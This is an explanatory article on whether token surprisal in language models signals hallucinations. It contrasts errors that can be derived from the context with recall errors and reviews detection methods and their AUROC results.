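# Token surprisal as a signal of hallucination: contradictions derivable from the context and errors of factual recall

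## What are surprisal and hallucination, and which errors can be derived from the context?

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text in its context, so less probable text has higher surprisal. Hallucinations are fluent but false answers. Developers use surprisal, alone or within more elaborate measures, to flag answers that may be false, on the assumption that an answer is more suspect if the model gave it a low probability. Collecting the score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities when it writes. How far the assumption holds depends on whether the evidence against the answer is in the text that the model received or only in the world outside it.

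### Surprisal

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next after a given text, called the context. Tokens are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In their first example of a next-token distribution, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the token drawn is "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The context therefore includes both the user's text and what the model has written so far.

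A model answers questions by the same procedure, without looking up the answer. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in the context, to "Darwin".

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before it. The surprisal of $y_t$ is

$$s(y_t) = -\log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

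and with the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and every further halving adds another bit. In the example above "all" has 1.18 bits and "that" has 3.64.

Surprisal comes from the theory of communication. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, chose a logarithmic measure of information partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much as one. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, applied surprisal to human reading and proposed that the time a reader spends on a word grows with the word's surprisal. This would explain why readers stumble at the last word of "the horse raced past the barn fell". Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, then proved that a word's surprisal equals the amount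 by which a reader must revise their probability distribution over the sentence's possible structures.

A word's surprisal depends on both the model and the context. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that different models give substantially different values for the same text. Small changes in how the input is framed can also shift these values.

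Surprisal is easy to confuse with entropy. Surprisal concerns the one token that the model produced. Entropy concerns the whole distribution before the draw, and it is the surprisal one should expect on average:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.75 bits, whichever one is sampled. A token's surprisal can differ greatly from the entropy. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to one token and 0.01 to another, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the unlikely token has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, the entropy and the surprisal of any date are both 8.5 bits.

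Shannon proved that in a long sequence from a source, the total surprisal divided by the length is almost certainly close to the source's entropy. A short answer has too few words for surprisal to average out this way, and for single words, surprisal and entropy are only loosely related. *Can Entropy Explain Successor Surprisal Effects in Reading?* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.45 between the entropy at a word and the surprisal of the next word in a corpus of English stories.

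Now take an answer of two tokens. The first had a probability of 0.5, and the second had a probability of 0.8 once the first was in place. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the rule for an answer of $T$ tokens as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

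Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the two surprisals, 1 bit and 0.32 bits, add up to $-\log_2 0.4 \approx 1.32$ bits. The mean is 0.66 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that mean, here $2^{0.66} \approx 1.58$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had picked each token from 1.58 equally likely options. Perplexity is mean surprisal on a different scale, so the two always rank answers in the same order.

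The 0.4 is the probability of one exact string of tokens, not the probability that the answer is true. Part of the remaining 0.6 may belong to other wordings of the same answer, such as "Darwin" instead of "Charles Darwin".

Surprisal also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the pretraining objective as the expected value of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives a training text $x$. Pretraining therefore aims to minimize the average surprisal of the training text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, on what Jurafsky and Martin put at hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and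 other instructions. This training changes the probabilities, so the two models can give the same answer quite different surprisals, and the tuned model's surprisal is no longer simply an estimate of how often such text occurs.

### Hallucination

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, which excludes misspellings and gibberish. For example, they asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are all plausible dates, but his birthday is in autumn.

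Most taxonomies sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text that the user provided. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary which claims that the FDA, the American drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized reports that the FDA approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the training data or the world, and the provided text can neither support nor refute it. The paper's example is "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed. Other researchers distinguish faithfulness errors, which depart from the context or the instructions, from factuality errors, which contradict reality. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) uses these terms.

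An answer can be factually correct and still contradict the context. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, which is the true year. That answer would be a mistake in a summary of the text, but it is a useful correction for someone who wants to know when Google was founded.

Researchers also define the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, calls an output intrinsically hallucinated if at least one of its assertions is logically incompatible with the input. In his example, a summary of an article about Paris adds a sentence about the largest rainforest in Europe, and he classifies the addition as extrinsic because the article does not mention forests. Agnimo and colleagues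 count any statement that the provided context does not support as intrinsic, so the same sentence would be intrinsic under their definition. A finding about "intrinsic hallucinations" in one paper may therefore be based on many sentences that another paper would have labelled extrinsic.

### Errors that the context exposes

A stricter distinction is more useful for judging surprisal. It separates errors by whether a careful reader could show that the answer is wrong using only the context, the answer, an understanding of the language, and the ability to count and calculate.

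An answer is a derivable inconsistency if it conflicts with what the context states or entails. For example, if a notice says that a museum opens at ten in the morning and closes eight hours later, a model that gives the closing time as "five" has made this kind of error. The notice doesn't mention six o'clock, but it entails that the museum closes then, so a reader can reject the answer from the notice alone. The founding year of Google in the example above is also a derivable inconsistency, even though the answer is true, because the context is enough to show the conflict. The rainforest claim is not, because an article that never mentions forests gives the reader no grounds for rejecting it.

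A recall error is a false answer to a question whose correct answer is not in the context and must come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. For example, when a model wrongly gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July, nothing in the question rules out that date, so even a careful reader could not find the error from the exchange alone.

An error that can be derived from the context may still be hard to detect. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. The word is in the prompt and has one D, so the error is derivable, and anyone who can read the letters can easily spot it. But a model receives the word as tokens, which may each cover several letters, so counting the Ds may be harder for the model. A wrong product of two ten-digit numbers is also derivable, since the two numbers in the context determine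 the correct answer, but hardly anyone would notice the error at a glance.

The two kinds of error also have different causes. According to Kalai and colleagues, a model miscounts letters because it poorly represents the pattern that counting follows. Birthdays have no such pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not retained. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, their analysis predicts that a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

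An answer can agree with its context and still be false if the context is false. Zhou and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-7B a made-up sentence saying that someone named Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, then asked it who the president of the United States was. The model answered in line with the made-up sentence. Its answer is consistent with everything in the context, so the error can be detected only with outside knowledge. Checking an answer against the context can reveal only conflicts between the two, so a reader who needs the truth has to rely on the context being true.

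Many real questions allow both kinds of error. For example, a model might be asked to add the number of American states to the number of planets in the solar system. The right answer is 50 + 8 = 58, but the question contains neither 50 nor 8. If the model writes "50 + 8 = 59", it has recalled both numbers correctly, and the context now contains enough to show that the sum is wrong. If it writes "50 + 9 = 59", the arithmetic is correct and the error is one of recall, perhaps because the model counted Pluto. If it writes only "59", a careful reader cannot show from the context that the answer is wrong, and even someone who knows the right answer cannot tell which step failed. The class of an error can therefore depend on how much of its working the model writes out.

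### The question

Researchers usually report how well a score picks out wrong answers as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three wrong answers have surprisals of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.4 bits, and two right answers have 1.0 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher surprisal in four of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The other two pairs both contain the wrong answer with 0.4 bits, to which the model gave the highest probability of all five. Doubling every surprisal would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The AUROC therefore measures discrimination but not calibration, which is the agreement between a confidence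 and the share of answers that are right at that confidence.

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty estimators, using AUROC and other measures, on one benchmark where the supplied context contained the evidence and three where it did not. The association between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and varied widely across benchmarks and models. The three models they used were all from 2023 and had 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest current systems. But it does rule out treating high uncertainty as a general sign of hallucination.

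A model computes the surprisal of its answer only from the context and its own parameters. If the answer contradicts something derivable from the context, the context contains the evidence against it, so the model could give the erroneous tokens a low probability, provided that its computation connects that evidence to the answer. With a recall error, any evidence against the answer would have to come from the same parameters that produced it. If those parameters hold little about the particular case, the probabilities may follow the answer prior, which is how typical an answer is for that kind of question. Does surprisal separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones in both situations, or only in the first?

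## How is an answer scored by its surprisal, and how well does the score find errors?

To score an answer, a developer needs the probability of each of its tokens, a rule for which tokens count and how to combine them, and a threshold above which to flag the answer. Each of these choices can change which of two answers looks worse, even when the model and the question stay the same.

### Answers the model wrote and answers someone supplied

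A program can record each token's probability while the model writes an answer. It can also feed the model a finished answer from elsewhere and read off the probability of each token given the ones before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. The formula for surprisal is the same in both cases, but when the model writes the answer itself, it has already used these probabilities to select the tokens.

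The selection is strictest under greedy decoding, where the program takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose that, for the capital of Australia, model A gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.25, while model B gives "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.35. If a tester supplies "Sydney" to model A, its surprisal is 2 bits, against 0.51 for "Canberra", so the score exposes the error. But model A never writes "Sydney" under greedy decoding. Model B does, with a surprisal of only 0.74 bits, while the correct "Canberra" would get 1.51 bits and look worse. Greedy decoding therefore removes the errors that surprisal would catch most easily and leaves those that the model rates as more probable than the right answer.

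A greedily chosen token has the lowest surprisal of any token at its position, and this is never more than the entropy there. So a greedy answer can have high surprisal only where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Random sampling can also choose tokens with higher surprisal, and model A would write "Sydney" a quarter of the time.

A test on supplied errors can therefore make a score look better than it will be on a model's own errors. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, ran one such test on sums of 13-digit integers. They made each wrong answer by adding a random number to the right one. In the hardest version, that number was between 1 and 10. Their proposed score clearly separated these derivable inconsistencies from the right sums, but the models had not made the mistakes themselves. Supplied answers are still the relevant case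 for a developer checking text that a person or another model wrote.

### Reading off the probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary, a model first computes a raw number called a logit. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad -\ln p_k = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_k$$

Software usually reports the log-probability, $\ln p_k$. Changing its sign and dividing by $\ln 2$ gives the surprisal in bits, so a log-probability of −1.0 is a surprisal of 1.44 bits. Surprisal can't be computed from a token's logit alone, because a token with a logit of 12 may be almost certain or almost impossible, depending on the logits of the other tokens.

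The program may also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so scores are comparable only at the same temperature. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06, which raises the surprisal of the less likely token from 2.3 to 4.1 bits.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of these numbers. For a closed model, access depends on the provider's API. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports that most APIs return log-probabilities for the leading candidates at each position, typically up to 20 of them. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, obtained log-probabilities for GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1, but they note that some providers offer none. When Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues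 (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested five candidates per token from the newer GPT-5.4, the API returned only one, which is enough to compute surprisal but not entropy.

### Which tokens count, and how to combine them

In "The capital of Italy is Rome.", only "Rome" answers the question. The other tokens can have high surprisal for reasons unrelated to truth, since a sentence can begin in many ways and a comma can often replace a full stop. Minut and colleagues found that their score gave false alarms mainly on punctuation and on the first words of sentences. They therefore asked a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to copy the short answer out of the long one, and checked that the copied string occurred there. They dropped the question after five failed attempts. Extraction succeeded for 87% to 94% of answers, depending on the dataset. Scoring only the answer tokens raised the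 average AUROC by about 24% for their score and by 9% for the plain logit.

Scoring an answer then requires reducing its tokens' surprisals to one number, usually by adding them, averaging them, or taking only the highest or the last. These methods can give completely different results, as three invented answers show.

| Answer | Surprisals (bits) | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
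| Right: a rare name, split into three tokens | 6.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong: a common name, one token | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong: a date with a false year | 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The sum and the maximum rank the right answer as the most suspect of the three, and the mean ranks it between the two wrong ones. Only the surprisal of the last token ranks both wrong answers as more suspect than the right one, and it does so by luck. Once a model has written the first piece of a name, the remaining pieces are often nearly certain, whether or not the name is right, so the last token would also give a low score to a wrong name that happened to have three pieces.

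Length distorts the other rules in different ways. A sum grows with every token, so long answers look worse than short ones. A mean can hide an error. If a 40-token answer contains one false year with a surprisal of 5 bits and the other tokens have 0.1 bits each, its mean is 0.22 bits, lower than that of a flawless answer with 0.3 bits per token. The maximum would find the year, but it also rises with length. If each token of a correct answer has a 2% chance of exceeding 5 bits, independently of the others, then 18% of correct 10-token answers contain such a token, and 87% of correct 100-token answers do. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) compromises between the mean and the maximum by scoring an answer by its least confident stretch of text.

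Experiments have not settled which rule is best. Pawar and colleagues compared the sum with the mean as part of a score that multiplies surprisal by how much an answer differs in meaning from other sampled answers. With GPT-5.4, the sum gave the higher AUROC on four of seven benchmarks and the mean on two, with one tie. In another of their tasks, reading amounts from handwritten cheques, the error may be in a single digit that the model could not read, and averaging over the whole answer can hide it.

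No rule for combining token surprisals corrects for a model splitting its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "Charles Darwin", 0.3 to "Darwin" and 0.2 to "It was Darwin". The right answer has a total probability of 0.9, but its most likely wording has a surprisal of 1.32 bits. If the model answers another question with a wrong year that can be written only one way, and gives it a probability of 0.5, that answer has a surprisal of 1 bit and so looks safer.

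A question may also have several correct answers. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for which their benchmark accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that divided its probability evenly among these four would give each correct answer a surprisal of 2 bits. The same problem arises when many specific names could correctly answer a question. High surprisal then reflects how specific the answer is, and a vague answer scores better than an informative one.

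### Setting the threshold

A score can rank answers fairly well and still fail as a detector because its threshold is in the wrong place. Shapiro and colleagues tuned one threshold per method on a mixture of ten kinds of task, used it throughout, and measured the results by macro-F1. The F1 for wrong answers combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent F1 for right answers. A detector that flags everything can score at most 0.5.

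On RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied documents, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63 but a macro-F1 of only 0.26. The F1 was 0.52 for wrong answers and therefore close to zero for right ones, so the threshold must have flagged nearly every answer. Perplexity contained some information about errors, but the common threshold discarded it. Low F1 values for simple scores therefore partly reflect how researchers set the threshold, and AUROC is the better measure of whether surprisal carries any signal.

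### Beyond the average

Two detectors from 2026 start from the idea that an average discards useful information about where in the answer the model was uncertain.

HALT, a detector built by Shapiro and colleagues, treats the 20 log-probabilities at each position as a time series. It adds five numbers per position, such as the entropy among the candidate tokens and the rank of the chosen token. A small recurrent network with 5 million parameters takes only these numbers as input, not the words of the answer. It processes the series forwards and backwards, averages the 15% of positions that it weights most strongly, and outputs a probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The training set held about 60,000 labelled answers from chat, question answering, summarization and the description of data tables. The test set added five kinds of reasoning task and a set of questions on world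 knowledge. All of the answers came from other sources, and the researchers ran them through Llama 3.1 8B to obtain the log-probabilities.

HALT reached a macro-F1 of 0.67 on the whole test set. A text classifier 30 times its size, which reads the words and was trained on RAGTruth, reached 0.64, and perplexity reached 0.34. A second text classifier, trained on the same answers as HALT, reached 0.62, so HALT's advantage does not come from the training data alone. HALT's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for a prediction based on answer length.

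In one ablation, HALT's network received only one log-probability per position, that of the token in the answer, and its macro-F1 was still 0.59. The best model that received only summary statistics of the whole sequence reached 0.43. Most of the information HALT uses is therefore already in the series of surprisals, and the alternative tokens add less. But the network has to learn how errors look in one particular model. When the researchers gave the detector trained on Llama the log-probabilities of Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, where random guessing in proportion to class frequencies gives 0.51.

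Villani and colleagues use entropy instead of surprisal and need no trained network. They first collect the entropies at every position of answers that a judge has marked as correct. For a new answer, they look up what share of these reference values lies at or below the answer's mean entropy $\bar h$, and what share lies at or below its highest entropy $h_{\max}$. The Calibrated Entropy Score is the geometric mean of the two shares:

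$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the shares are 70% and 95%, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 0.82$. Building the reference from all answers, right and wrong, performed about as well, so a developer does not need the judge if errors are rare.

The score comes with a proof that its error rates fall exponentially with the length of the answer. For a correct answer of $m$ tokens and a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, the chance of a false alarm is at most

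$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean entropy in correct answers and $\mu$ is the mean entropy at which the threshold sits. The bound is very loose for short answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5 between $\mu$ and $\mu_0$, it allows a false-alarm rate of 96% at 10 tokens and reaches 5% only at about 830. If one computes the entropy over the top 20 candidates alone, $\ln 20$ replaces $\ln d$ and about 54 tokens are enough for the same gap. The proof also assumes that the entropies within an answer are independent of one another, which is at best roughly true, and that wrong answers have a different distribution of entropies from right ones. If a model writes its errors as confidently as its correct answers, the guarantee does not help.

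Villani and colleagues compared the surprisal distributions of tokens in right and wrong answers, using ten models and eight question-answering datasets. Each model greedily decoded 500 answers per dataset, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The difference between the distributions was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, but small. In the median combination, the share of tokens above the best possible cut-off was ten percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, for example 40% compared with 30%.

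On Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models for which the paper gives full figures, the Calibrated Entropy Score had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.79. Perplexity's AUROC was always within 0.021 of the score's and was higher in 6 of the 16 cases. The researchers built the reference from the same answers they used to test the score, which may slightly inflate its AUROC.

HALT's large lead over perplexity is compatible with the near tie here. HALT was trained on thousands of labelled errors, and its lead is in macro-F1 under a shared threshold, which greatly lowers perplexity's score. Within a single dataset, where only the ranking matters, an unsupervised refinement of average surprisal adds little.

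### Spilled energy

Minut and colleagues work with logits. When a model writes "Rome", the logit of "Rome" at that step stands for the text up to and including that word. At the following step, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits stands for the same text. In an ideal language model, they argue, the two should be equal. They call the difference spilled energy and treat a large one as a sign of error. Written next to surprisal (in natural logarithms), with $z_t$ for the logits at step $t$, it is

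$$\text{surprisal} = \ln\sum_j e^{z_{t,j}} - z_t(y_t), \qquad \text{spilled energy} = \ln\sum_j e^{z_{t+1,j}} - z_t(y_t)$$

Only the step at which one takes the sum differs. (The paper's definition implies this sign, although the expanded formula beside it has the opposite one.)

The theoretical argument is weak. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step changes the spilled energy but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two models that behave identically could therefore have quite different spilled energies, and Minut and colleagues themselves note that nothing in the architecture or the training objective forces the two quantities to agree. The score also can't be computed from an API's log-probabilities alone, because the constant cancels out of them.

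The argument for spilled energy is therefore empirical. With the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the lowest spilled energy among the answer tokens had an average AUROC of 0.77 over nine benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for the plain logit and 0.66 for classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.73, 0.55 and 0.64.

The logit is a poor stand-in for surprisal, however, and the comparison depends on how one combines the token scores. The main results use the maximum for the logit. An appendix adds the minimum for the base version of Llama 3, which raises the logit's average from 0.57 to 0.73, above the 0.69 for spilled energy. Switching from maximum to minimum also seems to reverse whether a high or a low score counts as a sign of error. On IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROCs for the two versions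 of each score add up to exactly 1, as one would expect if the answers were single tokens and the two versions ranked them in opposite directions. A developer without labelled answers would not know which direction to choose, so the method may require labels even though it requires no training.

Some of the results are also suspiciously high. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, spilled energy had an AUROC of 0.9997 with the base Llama 3. If most of the model's mistakes come from wrongly giving the same label, a score that only responds to that label would do equally well.

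### One answer or several

The scores so far need only one answer, but semantic entropy needs several. A program samples, say, ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven answers agree and the other three share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and if all ten agree it is zero. Differences in wording do not raise the entropy, because "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" fall into the same group. But semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

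Pawar and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal in September 2026, on seven benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their token score, TopK, averages the token entropy over ten sampled answers and adds the variance of the answers' mean surprisal. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy was zero and TopK measured only that variance. The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-5.4.

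| Benchmark | Material in the prompt | Semantic entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | none | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| AmbigQA | none | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Financial Summaries | short text | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | short document | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | short document | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Long-Text QA | long document | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | image | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was often no better than guessing because the samples agreed. Depending on the benchmark, all samples had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions answered wrongly. When all samples agreed, TopK was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven benchmarks, but 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had a lower TopK than the median right answer.

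A classifier that combines both kinds of signal, trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and benchmark, and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. The ranking of methods is uncertain because each benchmark has only 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the best method's confidence interval overlaps with that of at least one other method. But semantic entropy fails repeatedly for a simple mechanical reason that testing on more questions would not remove.

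### With and without the evidence in the prompt

The averages in these papers mix questions that a model must answer from memory with tasks whose evidence is in the prompt, but some individual figures allow a comparison of the two. The cleanest comparison comes from Minut and colleagues, who used HotpotQA both with and without the supporting text. Its questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. The table lists the AUROCs from their main results, using the maximum for the logit and the minimum for spilled energy.

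| Model | Logit, without text | Logit, with text | Spilled energy, without text | Spilled energy, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 1B, tuned | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

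The logit finds errors better in five of the six models when they are given the text, sometimes by a wide margin. Spilled energy improves in three models, gets worse in the two Gemma models and barely changes in the other. This mildly supports the idea that evidence in the context makes errors easier to detect from the output scores. However, neither score is surprisal, and the two columns cover different errors because a model gets different questions wrong when it has the text.

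Other results show that token scores can miss errors even when the prompt contains relevant evidence. In Winogrande, a model must choose which of two things in a sentence a gap refers to. Both candidates are in the prompt, but choosing between them takes common sense. Spilled energy scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on this task with all four Llama and Mistral models. Pawar and colleagues built their Financial Summaries from fictional companies with similar names and figures. The models swapped these with high confidence, and no token score detected the errors well, although a careful reader could find them by checking the prompt.

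HALT's results on answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated itself support the same conclusion. Its AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, but 0.66 on questions about films and 0.59 on XSum, a set of news article summaries. HALT may do badly on summaries partly because they can contain additions that the article neither supports nor rules out.

The datasets of Villani and colleagues allow a similar check. GSM8K and SVAMP are arithmetic word problems, so the numbers are in the question, while NQ-Open and TriviaQA ask for facts. With Llama 3 8B, perplexity had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.78 on the arithmetic datasets and 0.57 and 0.73 on the factual ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it had 0.68 and 0.69 on arithmetic and 0.70 and 0.62 on facts. The AUROCs are slightly higher for arithmetic on average, but they differ about as much between datasets of the same kind. The datasets also differ in typical answer length and share of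 wrong answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the context. Isolating it requires changing the context while keeping the question and the answer fixed.

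## Does surprisal rise when an answer contradicts its context?

It should rise if the context settles the answer and the model uses it. Take the question of when a museum closes. Without further information, a model might give "five" a probability of 0.7 and "six" 0.2, because more museums close at five. "Five" then has a surprisal of 0.51 bits. Now add a notice to the context which says that the museum opens at ten in the morning and closes eight hours later. If the model's computation connects the notice to the question, probability moves to "six", perhaps up to 0.95. All other answers share the remaining 0.05, so "five" must have at least 4.32 bits. In general, when the entailed answer has probability $q$, the surprisal of any other answer is at least

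$$-\log_2(1-q)$$

This bound helps least with answers that the model writes itself. If a model writes "five" under greedy decoding, it gave "five" at least as much probability as "six", so it can't have made full use of the notice. Partial use may still raise the surprisal of the wrong answer. If the model gives "five" a probability of 0.5 and "six" 0.45, "five" has a surprisal of 1 bit, compared with 0.07 bits for a right answer at 0.95. But if the notice has no effect on the computation, the surprisal of "five" stays at 0.51 bits, which reflects only how common that closing time is.

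### Why predicting text could involve logic

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting text. But people mostly avoid contradicting themselves when they write, so logic affects which sentences follow which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into a proof. They define entailment in the usual way: sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ if $y$ is true in every possible state of the world in which $x$ is true. They begin with an imaginary speaker who picks at random from all the sentences that the speaker believes. In text by such speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

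$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

so that saying $x$ and then $y$ is as probable as saying $x$ twice.

A toy language shows why. John has zero, one or two cats, each with probability 1/3, and the language has only three sentences, "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". If he has two cats, two of the sentences are true and the speaker says each half the time. Otherwise only one is true. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. "At least two" said twice has the same probability, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The reverse entailment fails because "at least one" followed by "at least two" has probability 1/12, while "at least one" said twice has 5/12. "At least two" and "no cats" can't both be true, so the probability of one following the other is zero, which gives a contradiction in this language infinite surprisal.

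Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore covers "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief. If \$ marks the end of a text, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Each side compares saying $y$ with stopping. If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ adds no information, just as repeating $y$ adds none.

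The theorem holds for an ideal model, which matches the distribution of text exactly. Reading entailments between four-word sentences from raw frequencies would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly the number used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$. A neural network can generalize to sentences it has never seen, but the 2022 paper expresses doubt that this would be accurate enough. The formula depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that the sentence $y$ appears twice in a row. People so rarely repeat a sentence this way that a model can get this probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its training loss.

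The theorem also poses a problem for error detection, because Gricean speakers avoid redundancy as well as contradiction. After "I have two cats", they would say neither "I don't have a cat" nor "I have a cat". If models followed this pattern, high surprisal would flag both answers that contradict the context and answers that follow from it.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs with entailment labels. The score separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. Entailed sentences, though redundant, were more probable than they should have been under the theory. This reversal remained when entailed sentences were compared only with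 neutral ones, with contradictions left out, and it was stronger in models that predicted text better. But sentence pairs that depended on "and" or "or" mostly followed the original theory.

The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers, who always avoid redundancy. In six collections of books, encyclopedia articles, news, reviews and online answers to questions, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. For Gricean speakers, the figure would be less than 0.01%. Many of the examples repeated a point for emphasis, and others drew a conclusion from what came before. This helps with scoring answers, since an answer that draws the right conclusion from a text resembles the redundant sentences people write.

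### A direct test

Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, tested contradictions directly. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, which counts as a contradiction if the premise entails that it is false. The researchers measured the surprisal of the hypothesis's content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in four small open-weight models. They presented the hypothesis alone, directly after the premise, or in the frame "Since {premise}, therefore {hypothesis}". The main results use this last frame and average surprisal over the content words.

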